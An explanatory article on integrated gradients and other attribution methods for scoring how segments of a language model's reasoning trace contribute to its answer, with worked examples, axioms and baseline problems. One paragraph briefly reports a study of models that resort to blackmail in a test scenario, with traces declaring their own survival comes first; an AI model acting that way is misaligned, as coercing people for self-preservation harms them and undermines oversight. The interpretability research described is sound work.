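# Integrated gradients as a measure of how much each part of a reasoning trace contributes to a language model's answer

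## What does it mean to attribute an answer to parts of a reasoning trace?

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, divides a neural network's output among its inputs by giving each input a score for how much it contributed. Many large language models now write pages of reasoning before they answer a question, and this reasoning serves as input for the answer. The method can therefore score each part of the reasoning. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, did this with mathematical reasoning and used the scores to choose text for training models. How to interpret such scores depends on what "contributed" means, and the word has more than one reasonable meaning.

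### From tokens to an answer probability

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as an embedding, a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers. From the sequence of embeddings, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The computation at each position uses only that position and earlier ones (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026).

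Integrated gradients uses embeddings rather than words because it relies on in-between inputs. Anyone with access to a model's internals can feed it half of the vector for "Wait", but there is no way to feed it half of the word.

Answers often take several tokens. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a good model that has just read a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* gives a high probability to "Charles", and once "Charles" is in place it gives a high probability to "Darwin". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the two. In general, for a question $q$, some text $t$ after it, and an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$:

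$$P(a \mid q, t) = \prod_j P(a_j \mid q, t, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write out their working before answering, typically by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can mark. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it can be long. The twenty traces in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), all on difficult mathematics problems, averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. A segment is a stretch of the trace that an analyst treats as one unit. Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as a segment. Wang and colleagues use longer segments, starting a new one wherever a paragraph opens with a transition phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively".

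A model normally answers after it finishes reasoning, but it will continue any text, including a trace that has been cut short. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use this to follow an answer as it develops. They cut the trace after a sentence, add the marker that closes the reasoning and a few words that introduce an answer, and record what the model writes next. They then repeat this one sentence later. The answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer at such a point. It can be measured after any prefix of the trace, including an empty one.

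When a question has a fixed list of possible answers, a single run of the network at each cut gives the probability of every candidate, and *STEP* (2026) uses this method. For open-ended answers, it is easier to have the model answer many times and count the results. Wang and colleagues take 32 answers and use the share that are correct. This estimate is fairly noisy, because if the true probability is one half, 32 samples give a standard error of almost nine percentage points. A change of three or four points at one segment of one trace would therefore mean little, although an average over many segments can still be informative.

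(The answer probability is also a fact about a particular model reading a particular text. A stronger model may need only the first line of a trace that a weaker one needs in full.)

### What people want the scores for

One purpose of attribution is to understand the model. Bogdan and colleagues argue that sentences are a good unit for this because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. They hope that sentence scores will help people debug failures of reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail, and in which the traces contain declarations that the model's own survival comes first. Those declarations had almost no effect on whether the model went on to blackmail, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had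 more effect.

Another purpose is to save money, since long traces take time and computing power, and some of that text may do nothing for the answer. Datta and colleagues found that the forced answer of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after its last change. The 32% is an average over very different tasks. The answer almost never changed when the model was choosing a software tool, but it changed at least once on about half of the multiple-choice questions. Simple rules for stopping early cut about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by 2%.

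Wang and colleagues mainly want the scores for training. Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further) on long traces that some model has written. If much of a trace consists of repetition and abandoned starts, the model being fine-tuned learns to produce them too. With segment scores, a developer could keep the whole trace as context and train the model to imitate only the segments that matter.

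One score may not serve all these purposes. To shorten a finished trace, we need to know which segments the answer can do without, but to choose training text, we need to know which segments are worth learning to write. A segment could easily be unnecessary to a reader who has the rest of the trace, even though the model would not have written the rest without it.

### What counts as important

Wang and colleagues call a segment important if it moves the model from a wrong answer to the right one or raises the model's confidence in the right one. In both cases the probability of the correct answer rises, and the model switches from wrong to right when the rise is large enough to make the correct answer the most probable one.

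The definition should include confidence, because reasoning often doesn't change the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that on 67% of its test forecasting questions, a model that had to answer immediately gave the same answer it most often gave after reasoning. The reasoning mainly concentrated probability on the candidate that was already most likely. A definition that counted only changes of answer would give most of that reasoning a score of zero. The leading candidate can be wrong, and reasoning that makes a model more confident in a wrong answer lowers the answer probability.

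The definition leaves open which text without the segment to use as the baseline for measuring a change in answer probability. Two simple tests use different baselines. Sequential appending adds the segments in order and scores each one by how much the answer probability changes when it is added. Leave-one-out starts from the finished trace and scores each segment by how much the answer probability changes when that segment alone is removed or masked.

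Suppose a hall has 24 rows of 17 seats, 9 seats in the hall are broken, and the question is how many seats are usable. The correct answer is 399. A model might write the four segments below. The probabilities are invented. Before any reasoning, the answer probability is 0.20.

| Segment | Text | Answer probability so far | Sequential appending | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | I need 24 × 17 − 9. I could add up 17 twenty-four times. | 0.22 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
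| Wrong attempt | Alternatively, 20 × 17 = 340 and 4 × 17 = 58. That makes 398, and 398 − 9 = 389. | 0.10 | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| Derivation | Wait, 4 × 17 is 68. So 340 + 68 = 408, and 408 − 9 = 399. | 0.93 | +0.83 | +0.02 |
| Check | But just to be sure, 25 × 17 = 425, minus 17 is 408, minus 9 is 399. | 0.97 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The tests agree on the check because they make the same comparison for the last segment. They disagree on the derivation, which scores 0.83 when it is added and 0.02 when it is removed from a trace whose last line also contains 399. Wang and colleagues argue that both tests underrate segments that contribute indirectly, such as the set-up, so they use integrated gradients instead.

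### Keeping the later text or writing it again

Leave-one-out removes a segment from an existing text. One can also ask what the model would have gone on to write without that segment, and the answer may be quite different.

Suppose a committee needs a room for an event. Early in the meeting, the treasurer mentions that only £500 is left. The committee compares prices and books the small room, and the secretary records all of this in the minutes. If the treasurer's remark is then deleted from the minutes, a stranger reading them can still tell which room the committee booked, because the booking appears further down. But if the treasurer had said nothing during the meeting, the committee might well have booked the large hall.

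Crossing out the remark corresponds to the fixed-trace effect: the change in answer probability when someone alters a segment and keeps all later text as it was. Holding the meeting again without the remark corresponds to the regeneration effect: the change in answer probability when someone alters a segment and the model writes the later text anew. Write $s_i$ for the segment, $s_i'$ for its replacement (which may be nothing at all), and $s_{<i}$ and $s_{>i}$ for the text before and after it. Then

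$$\text{fixed-trace effect} = P(a \mid q, s_{<i}, s_i, s_{>i}) - P(a \mid q, s_{<i}, s_i', s_{>i})$$

$$\text{regeneration effect} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[P(a \mid q, s_{<i}, s_i, r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{r'}\big[P(a \mid q, s_{<i}, s_i', r')\big]$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are continuations that the model writes after the original segment and after its replacement, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many of them.

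The treasurer's remark has a small fixed-trace effect and a large regeneration effect. The line that records the booking has the reverse. If it is crossed out, the stranger can no longer follow the record, but in a second meeting with the same £500, somebody would have proposed the small room anyway. Macar and colleagues found this in real traces, where the model often produced the same idea again after they removed a sentence. They therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted how many attempts that took.

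The choice of measure can change which parts of a trace look important. When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations shifted the answers most. When they let the model write the rest of the trace afresh, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps mattered more. The data came from only ten problems and one model, but the pattern is what we would expect from the committee example, since a plan affects the answer through the text that follows it.

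There are still good reasons to keep the later text fixed, mainly that it takes less computation. The method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter et al., 2026) needs only about one run of the network for each unit of the question and the output, and it generates no new text. Resampling 100 times at every sentence of a 144-sentence trace requires 14,400 continuations, each of which may be thousands of tokens long. Wei and colleagues also point out that a user looking at a specific trace may want an explanation of that trace more than an account of all the traces the model could have written.

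Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* that responses to the same prompt vary so much in wording and structure that the effect of a small change is hard to isolate. They therefore change the prompt, hold the written response fixed, and compare the next-token probabilities at each position. Integrated gradients also works on a finished trace, so anyone who claims that it finds indirect contributions has to say which of the two effects they mean.

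### Contributing to an answer and being right

None of these quantities measures whether the reasoning is correct. The wrong attempt in the example contains a multiplication mistake, but the derivation takes its 340 from that attempt. Wang and colleagues expect this to be common, and they want wrong exploration to count as important when it helps the model reach the solution. The check's arithmetic is correct, but it adds only 0.04. A segment containing only the words "the answer is 399" would probably push the answer probability close to one, and so would a derivation in which two errors cancelled out.

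Real traces show the same gap. Datta and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reached correct answers but gave incorrect or misleading rationales. Macar and colleagues similarly distinguish a text's effect from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports the model's internal computation. A sentence can change what a model does next without accurately explaining why the model does it.

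## How do integrated gradients divide a prediction among its inputs?

A simple way to score an input is to change it slightly and see how fast the output changes. That rate is the gradient, and one backward pass through a network computes it for every input at once. For a linear model, multiplying each input by its gradient gives exactly what that input added to the output. If the output is $3x_1 + 5x_2$, the gradients are 3 and 5, so the inputs added $3x_1$ and $5x_2$.

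Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients and showed why plain gradients fail with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Here $\text{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the output equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. When $x$ moves from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and $x$ must account for the whole rise because it is the only input. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is 0 and so is the score.

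Answer probabilities flatten in a similar way. Once a trace has derived 399 and checked it, the probability of 399 is close to one, and a small change to the derivation or the check barely affects it. Gradients at the finished trace could therefore be tiny even for the passages that produced the answer.

### Adding up gradients along a line

Integrated gradients use the gradient at every point on the way to the input. We choose a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "no information", and move in a straight line from $x'$ to the real input $x$. The score of input $i$ is

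$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front of it is the distance that input $i$ travels.

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the point at $\alpha$ is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so its average is 1/2. The input differs from the baseline by 2, so its score is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which is the full rise in the output.

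A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With $m = 5$, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$. The score is 0.95 with 21 points and 0.99 with 101. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. Wang and colleagues use 50 for reasoning traces. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

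We can tell whether $m$ is large enough without knowing the exact integral, because the exact scores always add up to a number that is easy to compute. This property is completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

To prove it, let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

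We integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$. The right side becomes the sum of the scores, because each $x_i - x_i'$ is constant and comes out of its integral.

The proof requires the gradient to exist at almost every point on the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a case where it doesn't. If $F$ is the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs are equal at every point on the line. Neither partial derivative exists where the inputs are equal, so the scores are undefined.

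In a language model, the inputs are the coordinates of the token embeddings. Adding up the signed scores of a token's coordinates gives the token's score, and adding up the scores of a segment's tokens gives the segment's score. The total stays the same. In the example of the hall with broken seats, the answer probability was 0.20 before any reasoning and 0.97 after the whole trace. If the model also gave the answer a probability of 0.20 at the baseline, the signed scores would have to sum to 0.77.

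Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the segments. One segment could score +1.50 and the rest −0.73 between them. The scores from sequential appending also sum to 0.77 in that example, although individually they may be quite different from those of integrated gradients. Completeness is therefore a good check on the arithmetic but weak evidence that each segment has received the right score.

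### Other paths give other answers

The line from the baseline to the input doesn't have to be straight. For any piecewise smooth path $\gamma(\alpha)$ that starts at the baseline and ends at the input, we can define

$$\text{PathIG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The same proof shows that these scores also sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues call such methods path methods. Different paths can divide the same total in opposite ways.

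Suppose someone has $x_1$ left shoes and $x_2$ right shoes, which make $\min(x_1, x_2)$ pairs. One left shoe and three right shoes make one pair, and no shoes make none, so integrated gradients divide a total of 1 between the two inputs.

On the straight line, there are $\alpha$ left shoes and $3\alpha$ right shoes. Left shoes are scarcer throughout, so only another left shoe would help. Integrated gradients therefore give 1 to the left shoe and 0 to the right shoes.

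If we instead add the left shoe first and then the right shoes, the left shoe adds nothing because it has no match yet. The first right shoe completes the pair, so the right shoes get 1 and the left shoe gets 0. Adding them in the other order reverses the scores. The Shapley value averages over all orders and gives 1/2 to each side. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this function as an example, concede that preferring one of these divisions to the other is somewhat subjective.

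Other cases favour integrated gradients more clearly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a function that reduces to $x_1^{100} x_2$ when the baseline is zero. At $x_1 = x_2 = 2$ its value is $2^{101}$. The Shapley value splits this evenly between the inputs, because the product is zero if either input is zero. Integrated gradients give 100/101 of it to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$, in proportion to their exponents.

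The straight line is also more practical than averaging over orders, because $n$ inputs can be ordered in $n!$ ways, and following even one order takes $n$ runs of the network.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero is the same calculation as a cost-sharing rule from economics, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1974, long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Suppose several towns share a water system whose cost depends on how much water each town demands. The rule amounts to increasing all the demands in proportion, from zero to their actual levels, and charging each town, per unit of water, its average marginal cost along the way.

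### The axioms, and two claims that needed repair

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or in the altered data. A common test is to alter the pixels with the highest attribution scores and check whether the network's confidence in its prediction falls sharply. A sharp fall may mean that those pixels were important, or only that the altered image is unlike any in the training data.

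Besides completeness, they ask for the following:

- Sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and the outputs differ, then that feature gets a score other than zero. A companion axiom, often called dummy, gives zero to any feature that the function ignores entirely.
- Implementation invariance. Two networks that produce the same output for every possible input get the same scores, whatever their internal design.
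- Linearity. If a network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two other networks, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, then they get equal scores.

Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the one-input network shows. Two other methods of the time, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients. The chain rule doesn't generally hold for finite differences, so these methods can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function with different layers.

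The 2017 paper also made two uniqueness claims, both too strong. It claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, traced the first error to the theorem behind it, which comes from work on cost sharing. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. But a wrong attempt in a reasoning trace can easily lower the probability that a network assigns to the answer. Once negative scores are allowed, attribution along a path where an input reverses direction also satisfies all four axioms, and it can give an input a negative score even when the function never decreases.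 Lundstrom and colleagues therefore added an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which rules out negative scores whenever the function never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. The remaining methods are averages over monotone paths, on which each input moves in only one direction. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both belong to this family.

Lerma and Lucas found the problem with the second claim in 2021. Symmetry applies only when two features share both their input value and their baseline value, so a method can use straight paths in those cases and curved paths in all others without violating the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fixed this by adding affine scale invariance, which requires scores to stay the same when an input changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Integrated gradients is the only method that uses one monotone path and satisfies both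 axioms.

They also proved three other characterizations. One relies on proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Another requires that, of two inputs, the one with the larger gradient throughout gets the larger score per unit of distance travelled. The last starts from how the method divides products such as $x_1^{100} x_2$ and extends this to smoother functions in general.

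So integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the right set of axioms, but it is less clear whether those axioms suit language models. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think proportionality is a more natural requirement for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and they doubt that any one attribution method is best for every purpose. The axioms also assume that a baseline has already been chosen, which is the hardest choice for text.

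### Points between words

A photograph faded in from black is still a picture at every step, though a dark one. But the points between a token's embedding and the baseline normally match no token, and the model was trained only on real tokens. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021), Sanyal and Ren argued that gradients at such points can lead to poor scores.

Implementation invariance guarantees equal scores only for networks that agree on every possible input, including the points between words. Two language models could agree on every possible text and still get different scores if their outputs differ along the path from the baseline to the input.

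In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined the line from the baseline to the input in LLaMA-3.2, a left-to-right model. In their example, the model predicts that a person is a "liberal", and the gradient at the real input highlights the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero vectors gave most of the credit to the earliest tokens, and "Columbia" no longer stood out.

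The gradients at different points on the line explain why. Near the baseline, at $\alpha \approx 0.01$, they were large and fell off roughly exponentially with position in the text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, language models' tendency to attend heavily to the first few positions whatever those contain. Halfway along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The pattern matched the meaning of the sentence only near the real input, and by then the large early gradients had dominated the sum.

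They also compared integrated gradients with a method that multiplies each embedding by its gradient at the real input, which took about one-twentieth of the computation. The test replaced each method's highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. Across six models and two datasets, the second method did clearly better in six of the twelve settings, integrated gradients did better in one, and the two were within 0.01 of each other in the other five.

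This is a serious warning, but it doesn't apply directly to reasoning traces. Liu and colleagues faded in the whole text, including its first tokens. If the question stays fixed and only the trace is faded in, the first positions keep their real embeddings, and the distortion from attention sinks may be milder. Their scores were also vector lengths, which don't add up to the change in output as signed scores do. A test that inserts zero vectors also takes the model outside its training data.

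### What counts as no information

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input that carries no signal and gives an output close to zero. For images, they use a black image. One drawback is that a pixel that is black in the real picture has $x_i - x_i' = 0$, so it scores zero even if the picture shows a blackbird and its colour identifies it (an example from Lundstrom and colleagues).

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used a vector of zeros as the baseline. They acknowledged that this is not a valid input, but argued that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used the embedding of the padding token, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long. They applied it only to the question and left the accompanying image, table or passage unchanged. Wang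 and colleagues also use padding as the baseline for the trace.

Another problem is that the scores are not very informative when the baseline and the input lead to the same prediction. For this reason, Mudrakarta and colleagues left out of their study of questions about images every case in which the network's top answer was the same with an empty question. Such cases may be common, since the network kept about 44% of its original accuracy with no question. The same problem arises when a reasoning model already favours the right answer before it starts to reason. There is then little change to divide, and the scores may consist mostly of positive and negative amounts that cancel.

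An ordinary left-to-right model may have no good baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard training never teaches a model what a missing input looks like. If an analyst replaces a word with a zero vector, a random token or an arbitrary mask, the output reflects how the model extrapolates to strange inputs, which may have little to do with the word's role. Padding is unlikely to solve this, since developers normally set models up to ignore padded positions.

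Their own model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion model. During training, it learns to reconstruct text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been replaced with a special mask token. It therefore learns to treat a mask as giving no information about the token at that position. Masking a word produces a kind of input that was common in the model's training.

### Repairs and what they cost

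One fix is to route the path through real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) describes a procedure for a single word that places equally spaced points on the straight line and finds the vocabulary words nearest to each point. It then chooses among them so that the path keeps moving from the baseline towards the input word. The earlier *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* uses a similar idea and reports better results than integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings.

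These methods have to search the vocabulary at every step for every token, and they do not follow the straight line that the uniqueness results single out. They keep each point on the path at or near a real word, but a reasoning trace in which every token has been replaced by a neighbouring word is still not text that would have appeared in the model's training data.

Another fix, *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023), moves each word in turn along a straight line from the baseline to its real value, while every other word stays at its real value. The context is therefore always real text, which makes the inputs along the path much less strange. The method uses the mask token as the baseline when the model has one.

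But consider what the scores add up to. Write $x^{(i)}$ for the text with word $i$ at the baseline and everything else in place. Completeness holds along each of the separate lines, so the signed scores of word $i$'s coordinates sum to

$$F(x) - F(x^{(i)})$$

This is the leave-one-out score of word $i$. At the level of whole words, this repair uses many gradients to compute a number that one extra run of the network would give directly. Wang and colleagues chose integrated gradients because they think leave-one-out underrates indirect contributions, so the repair would bring back the problem they wanted to avoid. The scores of different words also no longer sum to the difference between the predictions for the full text and an empty one. For a trace of 4,200 tokens with 50 points per token, the repair needs 210,000 gradient computations, while the ordinary method needs 50.

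A third option is to average over many baselines. According to Lundstrom and colleagues, Erion and others proposed this for images, using training images as baselines instead of a black image. For reasoning, the baselines might be other traces. Every baseline is then a realistic input, but each needs its own path, so 20 baselines take 20 times as much computation as one. The points between two real traces are still mixtures of unrelated tokens. The scores also now compare a trace with typical other traces rather than with the absence of reasoning.

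Training with masks addresses the baseline most directly, but applying it to an existing model requires further training, and the scores then describe the altered model. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that took 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train. A trained mask gives the path a sound endpoint, but the points between the mask's embedding and a word's embedding still never occurred in training. Madsen and colleagues avoid these points by defining a token's score as the change in output when the mask replaces it.

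*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the split among features depends on both the baseline and the path. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured how much this can matter, using a model of the fruit fly's visual system small enough to test exhaustively. The model has 604 classes of connections between neuron types. Dhawan replaced the signal through each class in turn, recorded the effect on the model's behaviour, and compared these effects with integrated gradients scores.

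When both the scores and the interventions used zero as the replacement, their rank correlation on the main behaviour was 0.78. It dropped to 0.12 when the scores used zero but the intervention substituted an average signal. Recomputing the scores with a path built for the average signal raised it to 0.57. The mismatched scores still separated the 20 most important connections from the rest well, so a poor baseline may distort the sizes of the scores more than it changes which connections rank at the top. A fly's visual system is very different from a language model, but scores for a language model should also measure effects relative to the chosen baseline.

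### What completeness and linearity cannot guarantee

Suppose we had an ideal baseline and computed the integral exactly. It would be natural to read a large positive score as a sign that more of that input would raise the output, and a score of zero as a sign that the input doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that neither inference is valid in general, for integrated gradients or for any other method that is complete and linear. (Their linearity is a mild condition: if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.)

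The theorem assumes, first, that the feature can vary in some neighbourhood of its real value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption for simple kinds of behaviour.

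Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the real input and any score, some model in the class has both. With a single feature and a single baseline, completeness means the score must equal $f(x) - f(x')$. We can therefore choose any behaviour near $x$ and then adjust the function between there and the baseline so that $f(x')$ gives the score we want. Linearity extends this to models with many features.

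Now suppose that someone uses only the scores to decide between two descriptions of how a model behaves near an input, for example "rising" and "falling". Let sensitivity be the worst-case probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity the worst-case probability of not reporting it when the first is present. (This sensitivity has nothing to do with the axiom.) The theorem states that

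$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. No rule based on the scores alone can guarantee anything better.

In our earlier example, the function $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ gets a score of 1 at $x = 2$, even though increasing $x$ or slightly reducing it doesn't change the output. The score correctly gives the function's rise from the baseline, but it doesn't measure the slope at the input.

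Bilodeau and colleagues use the theorem to rule out inferences about whether the output is sensitive to small changes in a feature, which direction to move a feature to improve the output, and whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The result also extends to groups of features, which is relevant here because a segment is a large group of embedding coordinates.

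To check whether the worst-case theorem matters for networks trained in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether scores could identify the right direction of change or the features that mattered. Integrated gradients and a Shapley-based method were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. None of these networks was a language model, and each feature was a single number or pixel, so we can't infer from these results how well scores for whole segments would work.

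Despite the theorem, the scores recover the behaviour of linear models exactly, and the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes to the input. The theorem may also not apply if stronger assumptions about the model can be justified. One can also run the model on altered inputs and observe its outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works for functions with a known limit on their steepness, although in one example with ten features it took about 20,000 runs to detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms.

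The theorem covers only changes within a neighbourhood that excludes the baseline, so it does not apply to removing a segment completely. In the shoe example, integrated gradients give the three right shoes a score of zero, but removing all three leaves no pair. A segment with a score of zero could likewise be necessary to the answer, which we can test by removing it and running the model. For a trace of 30 segments, removing one segment at a time takes 30 runs, but trying every combination takes more than a billion.

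## How is a reasoning trace turned into segment scores?

Wang and colleagues cut each trace into segments, score every token with integrated gradients, and combine each segment's token scores into two numbers that measure the size of the segment's influence and how far its token scores agree in sign. A selection rule then sets a threshold for each number. The cuts don't affect the token scores, so anyone with those scores can try different cuts without computing new gradients.

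### Where to cut

A new segment starts wherever a paragraph opens with "Wait", "Alternatively", "However", "Not sure", "Going back", "Backtrack", "Trace back", "Another", "But wait", "But alternatively" or "But just to". If each line of the hall example were a paragraph, splitting at these phrases would give the four segments in the table.

Most of the phrases come from *Retro-Search* (2025), a method for improving traces that a model has already written. Where a trace switches to a new thought, the method has a model try continuing the old one instead, and forbids words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in the next step. The original list also includes "But", "Hmm" and "Hmmm". Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models, especially small ones, often use these three words as fillers, so they replaced "But" with the three longer phrases and dropped "Hmm" and "Hmmm". On traces from stronger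 models, these changes reduced the average number of segments per trace from 33.5 to 22.5.

Other papers split traces differently. *CoT-Evo* (2025), which recombines pieces of different traces, also splits at "Okay", "Let me", "I think" and "Got it". *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) puts each marker at the start of the new piece, so joining the pieces restores the trace exactly. *Think or Not?* (2025) lists sentence boundaries, human annotation and a second language model as ways to find the steps.

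Any list of phrases depends on how a particular model writes. Two approaches end up in one segment if the model switches between them without a listed phrase, and writing "Wait" in the middle of a single thought splits it into two segments.

### Scoring the tokens

R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B, a small reasoning model with about seven billion parameters, computes the scores. It takes the question and the trace as input, and the output $F$ is its prediction of the correct answer. The integration path goes from padding embeddings to the real embeddings in 50 steps.

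Adding up the integrated gradients of a token's coordinates gives one signed score for token $o_n$:

$$\text{IG}(o_n) = \sum_i \text{IG}_i(o_n)$$

A token's score is positive if the token raised the prediction of the correct answer along the path and negative if it lowered the prediction. The contributions of a token's coordinates can cancel in this sum, so a token whose coordinates contribute +0.30 and −0.29 gets a score of 0.01, the same as a token whose coordinates barely matter.

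Wang and colleagues chose 50 steps based on Sundararajan and colleagues' experience with the much smaller networks of 2017, so running the completeness check on each trace would be sensible.

### What the formula leaves open

Wang and colleagues do not specify whether $F$ is the probability of the correct answer or its logarithm, how they handle answers of several tokens, whether the path fades in the question along with the trace, or exactly which token serves as padding. Each of these choices can change the scores, so anyone repeating the work would need to take them from the released code.

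A logarithm gives more weight to changes at low probabilities. A rise from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 0.09 to the probability, and a rise from 0.50 to 0.97 adds 0.47. In natural logarithms, the rise from 0.01 to 0.10 is the larger one, at 2.30 against 0.66. For integrated gradients, the relevant fact is that

$$\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{P}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i}$$

Using the logarithm therefore multiplies the gradients at each point on the path by $1/P$. This gives more weight to points where the trace is still mostly padding, because $P$ is probably low there. The extra weight can change the tokens' relative scores unless their gradients stay in the same proportions all along the path. In the model that Liu and colleagues examined, the gradients were largest for quite different tokens near the baseline, halfway along and near the real input.

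Now suppose the model splits 399 into three tokens, one for each digit. The log-probability of the answer is the sum of three log-probabilities, so by linearity a trace token's score is the sum of its scores for the three digits. The probability of the answer is a product, so the product rule multiplies the gradient for each digit by the probabilities of the other two, and one unlikely digit shrinks the contributions of the others. Scoring only the first digit would be simpler, but it would not distinguish 399 from 389, the result of the wrong attempt.

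If the question stays fixed along the path, the trace's signed scores sum to the prediction after the real trace minus the prediction after a trace of padding. If the path also introduces the question gradually, the question's tokens receive part of the total, and gradients early in the path measure how a partly formed trace affects the answer to a partly formed question. Wang and colleagues later normalise the scores over the trace's segments, which removes the question's share but doesn't undo the effect of the changing question on the gradients.

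They write that the baseline is "typically" the embedding of the padding token. Some models have a dedicated padding token, while others reuse the token that marks the end of a text. Thousands of end markers in a row are an odd way to represent the absence of reasoning. Either way, the baseline is as long as the real trace, so the prediction at the baseline may differ from the prediction with no trace, which was 0.20 in the hall example.

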